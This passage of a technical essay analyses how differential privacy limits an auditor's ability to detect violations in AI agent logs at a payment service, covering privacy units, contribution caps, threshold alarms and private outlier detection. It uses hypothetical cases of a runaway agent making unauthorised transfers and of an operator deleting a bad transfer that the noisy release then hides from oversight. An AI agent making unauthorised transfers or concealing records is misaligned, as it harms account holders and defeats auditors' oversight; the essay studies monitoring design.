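Suppose the auditor asks for the violation count five times, each with fresh geometric noise at ε = 1, and goes with the majority. The verdict is wrong only if at least three of the five answers point the wrong way, which happens 12.4% of the time, compared with 26.9% for a single answer at ε = 1. But five answers bring the total ε to 5, and a single answer at ε = 5 would be wrong only 0.67% of the time, so repetition uses the privacy budget inefficiently. An exact composition formula from Kairouz and colleagues implies that no five separate answers at ε = 1 can get both error rates below 12.4%, whatever questions the auditor asks.

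Their paper also shows that adding up the ε values can overstate the combined privacy loss if the curator accepts a tiny δ. For example, under an earlier formula that the paper quotes and improves, 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01 have a combined ε of about 2.0 with δ = 0.00000001, instead of 10. This lets a curator answer many more questions about large groups, but it doesn't help to find the transfer, because the combined ε is well below the sum only when each answer reveals very little.

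The payment service has a monthly privacy budget of ε = 1, split evenly among 20 questions. An alarm that uses one question therefore has ε = 0.05 and must be wrong at least 48.8% of the time on one of the two logs. If the auditor gives up the other 19 questions and uses the whole month's budget on the alarm, the alarm must still be wrong at least 26.9% of the time on one of the two logs.

### A better detector before the noise

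Running a more capable detector on the raw log before the curator adds noise would not reduce the error. The calculations above already assume a perfect detector, so the count before noise is exactly one or zero, and all the error comes from the noise.

A good detector is still worth having, because one that marks only true violations gives the auditor a baseline of zero. If a poor detector marks a few hundred compliant actions every month, and the number varies, the auditor cannot tell whether a count of 201 includes a real violation.

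Checking each action against its own permissions gives a count with sensitivity 1. The problem is worse for detectors that look for anomalies, because they compare records with each other, so changing one record can change the status of many. Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, call outlier detection and privacy protection intrinsically conflicting tasks, and work out how large the sensitivity can get. They call a record an outlier if fewer than k others lie within some distance of it. Suppose k is 10, the distance is $100, and an agent made ten payments of $800, one of $900 and ten of $1,000. None is an outlier, because each has at least ten others within $100. Changing the $900 payment to $40,000 leaves each of the other twenty with only nine others within $100, so all 21 payments become outliers and the count rises from 0 to 21.

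Changing one record can therefore move this count by 21, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise must have scale 21. An alarm meant to distinguish one outlier from none would then be wrong about 49% of the time. With two features, such as amount and time of day, the sensitivity rises to 51, and it can grow exponentially with the number of features. Okada and colleagues add less noise, and so get more accurate counts, by taking account of the actual data instead of assuming the worst case. This method can remove the extra error that the comparisons introduced, but not the error that remains when one record decides the answer. Because privacy conflicts with identifying individual outliers, they publish noisy counts and the combinations of features in which outliers are most common.

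### Analysing the output afterwards

Post-processing rules out any rescue after the release, so a stronger AI model reading the same noisy count would face the same 26.9%.

The auditor can still combine the release with outside evidence. If a supplier complains about a missing payment, the auditor's estimated probability of a violation might rise from 1% to 50%, and an alarm at ε = 1 could then raise it to 73%. But most of the total increase comes from the complaint, and the supplier can usually say which payment is missing.

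### What the curator can still do

These limits don't apply to the curator's own analysis, because DP restricts only what the curator releases. The curator holds the raw log, so it can run an exact detector over all 1,000,000 actions, find the transfer and ask the bank to recall it. The drawback is that DP doesn't protect the raw log if somebody hacks the server. Asif and colleagues also assume a trusted curator who sees everything, and suggest that where none exists, several data holders could jointly simulate one with cryptography. They get around Claim 1 by weakening the guarantee for anomalous records while keeping it for normal ones.

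Any action by the service that the auditor can see also counts as a release. If the auditor sees the service suspend an agent an hour after the bad transfer, the auditor has learned about the transfer from an output with no noise in it. For the DP guarantee to cover these actions, the service would have to randomise them too, sometimes suspending innocent agents and sometimes leaving a guilty one running.

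The curator's access to the log is also a problem for the auditor when the curator is the payment service itself, which might prefer to delete the record of the bad transfer. The altered log is a neighbour of the original, so the noisy output would look almost the same either way. The deletion would be hidden from the auditor by the same inequalities that hide a firm's refund from a competitor. An auditor who sees only the differentially private output must rely on the curator to find the transfer, and on some other channel to learn of it.

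## Whose privacy is protected, and why the answer changes what can be detected

The limits on detecting the bad transfer apply when differential privacy protects one action at a time. The firms would probably want more protection, because a month of payments can reveal a firm's suppliers and prices even if each payment stays hidden. The curator therefore has to choose the unit of privacy, which is what may differ between two neighbouring datasets. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) compares private versions of systems that let a language model search confidential documents. Systems with the same ε could offer very different guarantees because they protected different units, covered different numbers of questions or exposed different outputs.

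A draft guide from NIST (2023) illustrates the problem with a coffee stand that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit of privacy is a single purchase, DP hides whether a particular purchase took place. It may not hide whether the customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200, because the sales records in those two cases would differ by far more than one purchase.

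### What each unit hides

The payment service could choose any of five units:

- Action: one logged step, such as a single transfer. This hides whether the step took place, but not a habit that shows up in many steps.
- Session: everything an agent does for one task, such as paying the week's invoices. This hides the task, but not a task that recurs every week.
- User: everything one person asked the agents to do. This hides a bookkeeper's whole month of instructions.
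- Agent: everything one agent did, whoever instructed it.
- Firm: everything that all of a firm's users and agents did. This hides even whether the firm is a customer.

NIST recommends user-level protection as the default. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) calls the choice of unit foundational but says designers lack detailed guidance on making it.

Neither a session nor an agent has a clear boundary. Session-level protection resembles w-event privacy, which *Chasing Accuracy and Privacy, and Catching Both in Differentially Private Histogram Publication* (2019) defines as protection for a set of w events that share one privacy budget. But an agent with a memory can carry a supplier's bank details from one session into the next twenty. Similarly, the unit of protection in URANIA, the Google system that summarises chatbot use, is one conversation, so Liu and colleagues guarantee less privacy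 to somebody who had 50 conversations than to somebody who had one. "One agent" could mean a single sub-agent, all the software that serves one firm, or every copy of a model.

A guarantee for a small unit extends to a larger one, but it weakens quickly. Under the group privacy rule, protection at ε for one record becomes protection at mε for m records. In Zhang's example, a system protects each record at ε = 10, so a patient with 20 records is protected only at ε = 200. The δ term grows even faster. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001, the bound on δ for two records is already about 2.2, and a δ above 1 guarantees nothing. For a typical firm with 100 actions, action-level protection at ε = 1 guarantees only ε = 100 for the firm. Reaching ε = 1 for the firm this way would require ε = 0.01 for each action, which makes the noise 100 times larger.

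### A faulty update and a runaway agent

Two different failures could each cause 500 bad transfers in a month at the payment service. A faulty software update could make agents at 500 different firms overpay one invoice each, or a single agent at one busy firm could run out of control and make all 500.

Under action-level protection, the auditor sees both. The curator counts the bad transfers and, at ε = 1, reports a number within 3 of the true count of 500 about 95% of the time.

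The faulty update can still be detected under firm-level protection. The curator can count the firms with at least one overpayment, and one firm can change that count by at most 1, so the answer is just as accurate. Even if the question uses only a twentieth of the monthly budget, 95% of answers fall between 440 and 560.

Firm-level protection prevents reliable detection of the runaway agent. All 500 of its transfers belong to one firm, so the log with them and the log without them are neighbours. At ε = 1, any alarm must be wrong at least 26.9% of the time on at least one of the two logs. The same limit applied to a single transfer under action-level protection, and it would still apply if the agent had made 50,000 bad transfers.

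| Unit of privacy | Faulty update: one overpayment at each of 500 firms | Runaway agent: 500 bad transfers at one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Visible | Visible |
| Session | Visible | Hidden if all 500 fall in one session, visible if they are spread over many |
| User | Visible | Hidden if one person gave all the instructions |
| Agent | Visible, unless all copies of the updated model count as one agent | Hidden |
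| Firm | Visible | Hidden |

The exception for the faulty update matters to anyone reading a vendor's privacy claims, because a vendor that treats all copies of a model as one agent can truthfully advertise "agent-level" privacy while hiding a fault that affects every customer.

### Capping what each firm contributes

When a firm-level count covers bad transfers rather than affected firms, its sensitivity is the largest number of bad transfers that any one firm could have. If the service lets each firm make up to 1,000 transfers a month, the Laplace noise at ε = 1 has scale 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,400, which would hide the faulty update as well.

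The usual remedy is contribution bounding, which caps how many records each unit may add. With a cap of 5, the curator counts at most five bad transfers per firm, so the noise has scale 5 and a standard deviation of about 7. The faulty update still adds 500 to the count, because each affected firm contributes one, but the cap limits the runaway agent's contribution to 5.

An auditor who raises the alarm at anything above 2.5 will be wrong about 30% of the time, whether or not the runaway agent is in the log. Raising the cap to 50 leaves the error rate unchanged, because the agent then adds 50 but the noise also has scale 50. The cap affects how well the auditor can detect faults that many firms share, but raising it doesn't make a fault confined to one firm easier to detect.

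For shared faults, *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) describes the trade-off in choosing a cap. Having no cap means a lot of noise, while a low cap discards useful data and biases the result. A cap of 1 works best for the faulty update, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that this cap also makes user-level protection essentially the same problem as protecting single records. But if the update had caused four overpayments at each of the 500 firms, a cap of 1 would show 500 bad transfers instead of 2,000.

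The timing of the cap also matters. NIST describes keeping each user's first k events, or a random k. If the curator cuts every firm to five random actions before looking for violations, only about 25 of the 500 overpayments remain. Keeping the first five actions of the month could be worse, since a firm might have taken all of them before the update arrived. The curator can avoid both problems by finding the violations first and then counting at most five per firm.

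The payment service's cap and budget reset every month, and NIST warns that limits that reset can be much weaker than permanent ones. A monthly cap doesn't protect activity that recurs every month. With monthly releases at ε = 1, a firm's total ε reaches 12 after a year. This accumulation also helps the auditor, because an agent that runs out of control every month becomes steadily easier to detect.

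### Something between an action and a firm

Protecting whole businesses is difficult even when nobody is trying to detect violations. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, studied a US government census of employment and wages. Adding only enough noise to hide one employee's data would reveal too much about a business, but adding enough to hide Disneyland Resort, with its roughly 36,000 employees, would make regional statistics meaningless. Some earlier proposals gave large businesses weaker guarantees, which Webb and colleagues consider hard to justify as policy.

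*Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a data release with a similar drawback. The release's designers set action-level protection to give 99% of users a chosen user-level guarantee, which left the most active 1% with a weaker one. For the payment service, the 1% would be its 100 busiest customers.

Webb and colleagues instead make a business's figures hard to distinguish only from nearby values. Everyone knows that Disneyland exists, so the aim is to stop outsiders from estimating its payroll too precisely. In a simple version for the payment service, the curator could add Laplace noise with scale 50 to a firm's count of bad transfers, making it hard to distinguish from any count within 50 of it. An alarm set at 250 would then catch the runaway agent with an error rate of about 0.3%, while a single bad transfer would stay almost completely hidden. The firms would have to accept that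 the same rule, applied to refunds, could reveal that one of them had issued 500 rather than none.

*Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019) offers another compromise by protecting everything a user contributes about one chosen element. If the element were a supplier, DP would hide all of a firm's payments to that supplier. The runaway agent's 500 transfers would then be hidden if they all went to one account, but visible if they went to 500 different accounts.

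### The people in the record of a bad transfer

So far each record has had one owner. The record of the unauthorised transfer involves several parties, who want different things.

The bookkeeper who instructed the agent may fear being blamed. The account holder who lost the money wants the transfer found, but may not want the auditor to see all the records around it. The payee might be a thief, or a stranger who received a payment by mistake. Out-Law News reports that the European Data Protection Board classes the recipient of a customer's transfer as a "silent party" under EU payment rules. The law firm Elvinger Hoss' *PSD2 not incompatible with the GDPR but attention required* explains that silent parties have no direct contract with the service that handles their data.

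The agent may also have read invoices and emails that name people who had no part in the payment. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a report from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that an organisation's duty to be open about its use of personal information extends to people it has no direct relationship with.

The operator, in this case the payment service, has a different interest, which is commercial confidentiality. It may want to keep its controls secret from attackers and its failures secret from customers, and contracts or trade-secret law can deal with both. To hide the operator with DP, the curator would have to treat the operator's entire log as one unit, and then no report about the service could be informative.

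Protecting several parties at once can hide more than protecting each firm. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) study this problem with emails, which can contain private information about the sender and every recipient. They attribute each message to all of these people, then select messages so that nobody appears in more than a set number. Choosing the largest permitted set is easy when each record has one owner, but it is NP-hard when records have several, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case, so they use an approximate method. In *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025) handle very large datasets by keeping a record only if all its owners are still within their limits.

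If the faulty update sent all 500 overpayments to the same wrong account, a cap of 5 per firm would leave all 500 in the count. Adding a cap of 5 for the payee would leave at most 5, making the fault as hard to detect as the runaway agent. This is a serious drawback, because a thief who collects from many victims is what an auditor would hope to see in aggregate data. A guarantee that protected only compliant parties could exclude the thief, but the curator would first have to distinguish the thief from an innocent payee.

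Ganesh and colleagues protect the contents of messages but treat the pattern of who wrote to whom as fixed. In a payment log, this would leave unprotected the fact that a firm paid a debt-collection agency, which may be more sensitive than the amount. They also select messages without looking at the contents. A curator who copied this method could not pick out the violations before applying the cap, and would lose most of the overpayments for the same reason as with random sampling.

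### Reporting an agent's conduct without its customers

One could argue that the bookkeeper may deserve privacy but an AI agent's mistakes do not, because the agent is not a person. The ICO agrees that agents are not legal entities and should not be treated as such, and it says that the organisations using them remain responsible for personal information.

That is true of the agent, but the log mostly describes the people and firms it works for. The entry "Firm X's agent paid a dental clinic $4,200 at 23:40" reveals something about the firm, the clinic and possibly a patient. If thousands of firms use version 4.2 of an agent, the entry "An agent running version 4.2 paid an invoice without checking the changed bank details" reveals almost nothing about any of them or anyone else.

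A reasonable test is whether the report would read the same if the transfer had belonged to any of the other firms. Reports of a fault in a shared model, a missing check or an excessive permission will often pass. A report fails if the agent works for only one firm, or if an exact time or amount would let someone match the report to a bank statement.

The service could also run the same version of the agent on an invented invoice with altered bank details. If the agent pays it, the service can publish the whole test without including any customer's data. This works well for showing that an agent is unsafe, less well for failures that rarely recur, and not at all for establishing who should get their money back. It also doesn't formally satisfy DP, because if the real transfer prompted the service to run and publish the test, the publication reveals that such a transfer occurred.

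### Records that depend on each other

*Composition Properties of Bayesian Differential Privacy* (2019) reports Kifer and Machanavajjhala's observation that DP may not work as expected when records depend on each other. The 300 bad transfers are related in this way because they all came from one stolen credential, so protecting each transfer separately does little to hide the theft.

Making the firm the unit of privacy solves this within a firm, but it requires more noise. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) points out that treating T correlated measurements as a single group requires noise roughly proportional to T, which can make the data useless. Under its alternative, Pufferfish, the data holder specifies which facts to hide and how the records might depend on each other, then adds enough noise to hide those facts under those assumptions. If an agent's payments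 on Monday are little help in predicting its payments on Friday, much less noise may be enough. But the guarantee then depends on a model of how the agent normally behaves, and an agent that is out of control may not fit that model.

Records from different firms also depend on each other, because the firms share software. If a report shows that nearly all the firms with the faulty update overpaid, anyone who knows that Firm X installed it can infer that Firm X probably overpaid too. Firm-level DP permits this inference, just as it permits the smoker's insurer to learn from a study. The inference may even help Firm X by giving it a reason to check its accounts.

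### A privacy budget for a whole session

An agent session can involve dozens of steps, any of which may release information. Lahjouji and Colaco call combining protections across these steps the most important technical gap in agent privacy. The ε values of several DP releases can be added together, but nobody has a general method for combining them with other kinds of protection, such as an access-control decision on a database query and a separate protection on document search. It is also unsettled whether a system should enforce its policy at each query, at each tool call, at each write to memory, or over the whole path.

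Tighter composition formulas barely help in a long session where each step uses a large ε. For 100 answers at ε = 2, Zhang calculates a combined ε of 199.6 with δ at one in a million, compared with 200 by simple addition.

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) deals with part of the problem by fixing the number of private calls before the agent starts. Failed attempts and retries count toward this number, and the agent must stop once it reaches the limit. The privacy analysis pads the record of calls to the limit with dummy entries that don't depend on the data. One example allows four candidate prompts with up to eight attempts each, at ε = 0.025 per attempt, so the total is at most ε = 0.8 over 32 attempts.

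Another approach is to add noise only once. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that send a person's medical measurements to outside services. If the agent adds fresh noise for every request, a service can combine the answers to estimate the original values. In the paper's experiments, an attacker's error in reconstructing those values fell from 21.8% after one query to 6.2% after 16. The paper's system, RootGuard, adds noise to each original value once and calculates everything else from the noisy versions, so an attacker learns nothing more from further queries. The payment service could do the same with its monthly totals if it knew in advance which totals the auditor would need.

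Budgets can also belong to individual records rather than to the whole log. Zhang describes a document-search system, MURAG, that deducts from a document's budget only when the document is relevant to a query, and stops using the document when its budget runs out. *PlanTwin* (2026) tested a comparable limit on disclosures, without DP, over a session of 58 agent tasks. The system excluded eight objects altogether for exceeding their budgets, yet the agent's plan-quality score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767.

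This is good for an agent trying to finish its work, but the same method could badly mislead an auditor. If each firm had its own budget, questions about bad transfers would draw on the budgets of only the firms that had some. The runaway agent's firm would use up its budget first, and the curator would drop it from later answers while thousands of compliant firms remained. The curator couldn't announce the exclusion, because that would reveal which firm had the bad transfers.

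## Thresholds, alarms and tail statistics under differential privacy

An alarm can detect the faulty update under almost any unit of privacy because the update affected 500 firms, but it can't detect the single bad transfer, which affected only one. The alarm starts to work at some number of firms between one and 500, without any weakening of the DP guarantee.

### How many violations an alarm needs

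Suppose an auditor wants to catch a problem that affects k protected units. The curator counts the units with a violation, adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, and the auditor raises an alarm if the result is above k/2. A false alarm needs noise above k/2 and a miss needs noise below −k/2. Each has probability

½ · e^(−εk/2).

Setting this to 1% gives k = 2 ln(50)/ε, or about 7.8/ε. The alarm requires violations by 8 distinct units at ε = 1 and by 79 at ε = 0.1. If the alarm is one of 20 questions that equally share a monthly budget of ε = 1, it requires violations by 157.

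Eight bad transfers in a million actions is a rate of 0.0008%. For an auditor reading a random 1% of the log to have a 99% chance of seeing a bad transfer, the log would need to contain about 460 of them. So once a violation has happened a few times, a private alarm is much better than sampling, and the auditor sees no raw records.

Group privacy limits how few violations any ε-differentially private alarm can reliably detect. Logs with and without k violations differ in k records, so an alarm can multiply the odds that the violations occurred by at most e^(kε). An alarm with false-positive and false-negative rates of 1% multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.01 = 99, which requires kε to be at least ln 99. No ε-differentially private mechanism can achieve these error rates with fewer than about 4.6/ε violations, or 5 at ε = 1 and 46 at ε = 0.1.

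In fact no mechanism gets down to that limit, because the alarm must also be private on all the logs in between. Take an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate at ε = 1 and add violations to the clean log one at a time. Each addition can multiply the chance of an alarm by at most e, and can divide the chance of silence by at most e. Applying both rules at every step gives the best that any alarm could do:

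| Distinct units with a violation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible chance of an alarm | 1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 20% | 55% | 83% | 94% | 97.7% | 99.2% |

The chance first reaches 99% at eight units, so at this setting no alarm can require fewer violations than the simple noisy count.

### Checking every day

An auditor who checks once a month could let a faulty update run for weeks. Daily checks don't add to the privacy loss if the unit of privacy is a single action. Each action belongs to only one day, so the curator can release every day's count at ε = 1 and the total for each action is still 1. But a year of daily checks has 365 chances of a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 1%, the auditor must raise the threshold to about 10. There must then be 14 bad transfers in one day for the auditor to have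 a 99% chance of catching them that day.

Protecting whole firms is harder. Suppose the curator is asked each day how many firms had a bad transfer. One firm could have a bad transfer every day and so change all 365 answers. If the curator splits ε = 1 equally among the answers, the noise in each has scale 365, and a reliable alarm needs about 5,000 affected firms on the same day, half the payment service's customers.

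The sparse vector technique avoids most of this cost by charging the privacy budget for alarms and not for quiet days. Its core is an algorithm called AboveThreshold, which Wang, in *Lecture 4 SVT, Linear Query Release (Part II) and Private Selection*, reproduces from Dwork and Roth's book:

1. The curator adds Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to the threshold, once.
2. Each day, the curator adds fresh Laplace noise with scale 4/ε to that day's count.
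3. If the noisy count is below the noisy threshold, the curator reports "below" and carries on.
4. The first time the noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, the curator reports "above" and stops.

Under ordinary composition, every answer adds to the privacy loss. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) contrasts this with a more careful analysis, in which the total loss is ε however many questions the auditor asks. The total stays fixed because all the days share one noisy threshold. Removing a firm changes each day's count by at most 1. If the threshold's noise also shifts by 1, every day without an alarm stays that way. Shifting noise of scale 2/ε by 1 adds ε/2 to the privacy loss. Only the noise on the alarm day's count needs a separate shift, of at most 2. Because that noise has scale 4/ε, the shift adds at most the other ε/2.

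Dwork and Roth proved how accurate the algorithm is. In the version that *Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) gives, the following holds with probability at least 1 − β over k questions with threshold T: any count reported as "below" is at most T + α, and a count reported as "above" is at least T − α, where

α = (8/ε) · ln(2k/β).

For 365 daily checks at ε = 1 with a 1% chance of failure, α is 8 · ln(73,000), or about 90. The threshold must be about 90 to rule out false alarms on days without violations, so an alarm is guaranteed, apart from that 1% chance of failure, only when about 180 firms are affected on one day. Checking more often raises α only slightly, because α grows with the logarithm of the number of checks, k. With hourly checks for a year, α is about 115.

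The theorem's bound is conservative, though. *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) writes the same guarantee as a failure probability of 2k · e^(−αε/8). For an error of 50 over 365 days, this is more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the algorithm may still work well. A direct calculation from the two noise scales gives a threshold of about 40. About 58 affected firms in one day are then enough to trigger an alarm, with a 1% chance of a false alarm during the year and a 1% chance of missing the problem on the day. That is far more than the 8 firms a single check needs, but far fewer than 5,000.

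After the alarm the algorithm stops, and restarting it uses more of the privacy budget. In Wang's version, an auditor who wants up to five alarms splits ε into five equal parts, which makes α five times larger, about 450. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) uses a newer variant by Cohen and Lyu whose privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of alarms. This variant needs a δ term and adds a fixed privacy loss that depends on δ. With δ at one in a million, and ignoring the formula's omitted constants, it loses less privacy than Wang's version only after about 36 alarms.

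The alarm reveals the day, but not how many firms were involved or which ones. Wang's method also releases the number, but it doubles the privacy budget. The day may be enough to trace a shared fault, since the payment service can look up which update it installed just before.

### Failures nobody thought to count

An auditor must decide which kinds of violations to count before counting them, and so will miss kinds they don't expect, such as agents misreading Hungarian invoices. The curator could instead group violations by cause, by the tool involved or by the account that received the money, and publish the list of groups. But if a group contained only one firm, listing that group would reveal the firm's record.

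This problem is called private partition selection. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) defines it for users who each hold a set of items, where the range of possible items may be unknown or infinite. The curator publishes some of the items, and adding or removing one user's whole set must barely change the probability of any published list.

The simplest method counts the firms in each category, adds noise to each count and publishes the categories whose noisy counts are above a threshold τ. Suppose each firm has only one category. A category with one firm should get through with probability at most δ, so

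½ · e^(−ε(τ − 1)) = δ, which gives τ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the threshold τ is about 14. A category with one firm appears only if the noise exceeds 13.1, which happens one time in a million. A category with 14 firms appears a little under half the time, and one with 19 appears at least 99% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.1 raises τ to about 132.

The threshold is higher than the 8 firms needed for a count because the category's name comes from the protected data. If a category has only one firm, removing that firm from the log removes the category too, so the chance of reporting it can be at most δ. Each additional firm can multiply that chance by at most e and add at most another δ. The chance can't exceed 26% with 13 firms or 70% with 14, so no other rule does much better than the simple threshold when each firm has one category.

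A real firm may have several categories. *DP-SIPS* (2023) includes a method that gives a firm with nine categories a weight of 1/√9, or one third, in each. The curator adds Gaussian noise to each category's total weight and sets the threshold high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the categories that belong to that firm alone is published. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026), which uses a related definition of privacy, proves that for some settings no rule is optimal once a user can contribute two items. A rule that ignores one of the items can publish the other more often than a supposedly optimal rule could.

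Some deployed systems for monitoring AI use apply similar size cut-offs. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes another design, which uses a list of concepts fixed in advance without looking at the protected records. Each record has a total weight of at most 1, spread over a few of these concepts, and the curator scales down the weights of any user whose combined weight exceeds a fixed bound. The curator then releases the heaviest concepts with noisy weights, and a language model writes a report from them. A separate checker rejects any statement that the released numbers don't support.

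Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews. For agent logs, a fixed list of failures would let an auditor compare one month with the next, but it would omit any failure that nobody foresaw. Partition selection can reveal a new kind of failure if enough firms have already experienced it.

### Running totals

Some problems build up too slowly for a daily alarm to catch. An auditor might want a running total of bad transfers since January, updated every hour. The curator could release each hour's count with noise and let the auditor add them up, but the total's error would grow with each count added. At ε = 1 with action-level protection, the standard deviation of that error grows from 1.4 after one hour to about 132 after a year.

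The standard remedy for this problem is continual counting, which uses a tree of time blocks. The curator releases noisy counts for blocks of 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours and so on, up to 8,192 hours. Each action falls into as many as 14 blocks, so the noise on each block must have scale 14. But the auditor can build any running total from at most 13 blocks instead of thousands of hourly counts, which keeps the standard deviation of the total's noise to about 71 or less. This advantage depends on having many time steps. With 365 daily counts, simple addition gives a standard deviation of 27 at the end of the year, while the tree can give one as high as 36 on some days.

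### Detecting an outbreak

An auditor may care more about a sudden change in a total than about the total itself. *Achieving differential privacy for k-nearest neighbors based outlier detection by data partitioning* (Rauch, Olatunji and Khosla, 2021) describes an approach by Fan and Xiong, who release a noisy series of counts and then run an ordinary detector on it. Because the detector only post-processes the released counts, it causes no additional privacy loss.

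Fan and Xiong's case study was about influenza outbreaks. Hospitals report the number of cases each day, and over ten years one patient could in principle be in every daily count. That would make the sensitivity about 3,650 and require far too much noise. Fan and Xiong argued from US hospital statistics that an average person has about a 1.4% chance per year of an emergency visit with a relevant diagnosis, so 99.9% of patients would appear at most twice in ten years. They therefore set the sensitivity to 2. A filter then smoothed the noisy series by predicting each day's count and correcting the prediction when the noisy count arrived.

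They tested this at ε = 1 on six sets of simulated data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, using three standard outbreak detectors. The simplest raises an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above the previous week's average. On data averaging 90 cases a day, the most sensitive detector found 35.48% of outbreak days using the exact counts and 35.25% using the private ones. Privacy made little difference to detection there, although the detector missed most outbreak days either way. On data averaging about one case a day, the private version produced more alarms, including more false ones.

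Privacy noise matters less when the count already varies a lot. Suppose the payment service has about 20 bad transfers a day, with random variation of about 4.5. An alarm set at three standard deviations would need 13.4 extra bad transfers using exact counts and 14.1 using private counts at ε = 1 with action-level protection. One more bad transfer would be undetectable in such a log even without differential privacy. A detector that looks for changes also stops flagging a steady problem after a week, because the problem is by then part of the baseline.

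The weak point is the assumption that every patient has the same small chance of a visit. Fan and Xiong acknowledge that people who are often ill may exceed the limit, and suggest that they could opt out of the data. An auditor can't let the runaway agent's firm opt out, because that is the firm the auditor is looking for.

The payment service could enforce the limit instead of assuming it, by counting each firm on at most two days a year. An alarm would then require about 28 affected firms in one day, half as many as with AboveThreshold. The service would count the runaway agent's firm on its first two bad days and leave it out after that.

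### The largest transfer

Auditors often start with the biggest payments. Suppose every ordinary payment is below $5,000 and the unauthorised transfer is $48,000. An exact query for the largest payment would reveal the transfer, but one record can change the result by almost $50,000, the most the service allows. At ε = 1 the Laplace noise would therefore need a scale of about $50,000, which is too large to reliably distinguish a log with the transfer from one without it.

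A monthly total has the same sensitivity, though clipping, the usual remedy, works well for the total itself. The curator counts any payment above $5,000 as exactly $5,000. This reduces the noise by a factor of ten, and the total loses only $43,000 from the one large transfer. But as with the cap on each firm's bad transfers, the large transfer's contribution shrinks along with the noise, so moving the clipping point doesn't make that transfer easier to detect.

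Quantiles are easier to release. The auditor could ask for the amount that 1,000 of the month's payments exceed. The exponential mechanism, a standard method for choosing privately among possible answers, gives each candidate a probability that falls exponentially with its error. Here the error is the difference between 1,000 and the number of payments above the candidate amount, and one action changes it by at most 1. If there are five million possible amounts in whole cents and few payments share an amount, the chosen amount is within about 40 ranks of the right one 99% of the time at ε = 1.

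This is accurate enough to show that a fault has inflated hundreds of payments, but it is no use for finding the largest payment. The mechanism could return an amount that 40 other payments exceed, or any amount between the true maximum and the cap, since those all fit the question equally well.

### Noise that depends on the data

The sensitivities so far are calculated for the worst possible log. In real logs, changing one record usually has a much smaller effect. The median payment could in theory jump by $50,000 when one record changes, but it hardly moves if hundreds of thousands of payments are close to $800. The local sensitivity is the largest change that one record could make to the answer from the actual log. The curator can't use it directly to set the noise, because the amount of noise would then depend on individual records and could reveal information about them.

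Smooth sensitivity is a safe version of this idea. It takes into account the local sensitivity of every other possible log, but discounts each one by its distance from the actual log:

S*(x) = the largest value of LS(x′) · e^(−β · d(x, x′)) over all logs x′.

Here LS is the local sensitivity, d is the number of records in which the two logs differ, and β depends on ε and δ. For the median, a log where one record makes a big difference is many thousands of changes away, so the discount reduces that log's local sensitivity to almost nothing. Smooth sensitivity doesn't help with the largest payment. Changing one ordinary payment to $50,000 raises the maximum from under $5,000 to $50,000, so the local sensitivity of a clean log is over $45,000.

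Okada and colleagues used smooth sensitivity to count outliers privately. They tested it on one synthetic and one real dataset, each with 50 records and 5 outliers. The standard deviation of the noise was 10 to 30 times smaller than with the worst-case method, and it was below 7 when ε was 0.7 or more. They call the method sufficiently practical in this setting.

That seems too generous for the task they describe, checking whether a dataset contains any outliers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 7, an alarm meant to distinguish five outliers from none is wrong about 36% of the time. They also set δ to 0.01, which is high for a dataset of 50 records. The time to calculate the smooth sensitivity also grows exponentially with the number of records in the worst case, and Okada and colleagues say larger datasets will need a more efficient algorithm. A log of a million actions is 20,000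 times larger than their test data.

### Finding where outliers cluster

The second method from Okada and colleagues reports where outliers are most common, but not how many there are. In a payment log, it might show that they cluster when the recipient's country and the time of day are considered together. Asking for a noisy count for every combination of features would exhaust the privacy budget, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of features. The curator instead uses the exponential mechanism to pick a combination, scoring each one by its outlier count divided by an upper bound on that count's sensitivity.

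Their tests searched for the right features in datasets of 235 to 500 records with 10 outliers each. Precision fell as the search returned more features, because each one received a smaller share of the privacy budget. They say precision and recall should be well above one half for practical use, and suggest that a larger ε of 0.8 to 1.6 might be acceptable.

A small example shows why 10 outliers give such a weak signal. Suppose two of ten features contain 10 outliers each and the other eight none. In their setup, the sensitivity bound for one feature is 7, so each of the two features scores 10/7. Setting the mechanism's parameter to 1 guarantees an overall ε of 2. A feature with outliers then has a weight of e^(10/7), about 4.2, against 1 for a feature without them, so the mechanism's first pick has outliers only 51% of the time. If the two features had 100 outliers each, the first pick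 would almost always be one of them.

A single record can be scored exactly if it is outside the protected data. Rauch and colleagues protect a reference set of normal records and score new ones against it. They divide the range of possible values into a grid and add Laplace noise to the number of reference records in each cell. A new record gets a high score if it is far from the well-populated cells. They report results close to those of non-private methods on five benchmark datasets.

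A bank could use this to check whether a suspicious payment looks unusual compared with the ordinary payments of 10,000 firms, while those firms keep their full DP guarantee. But the bank must be entitled to see the suspicious payment and must have already picked it out.

### What the alarms catch and miss

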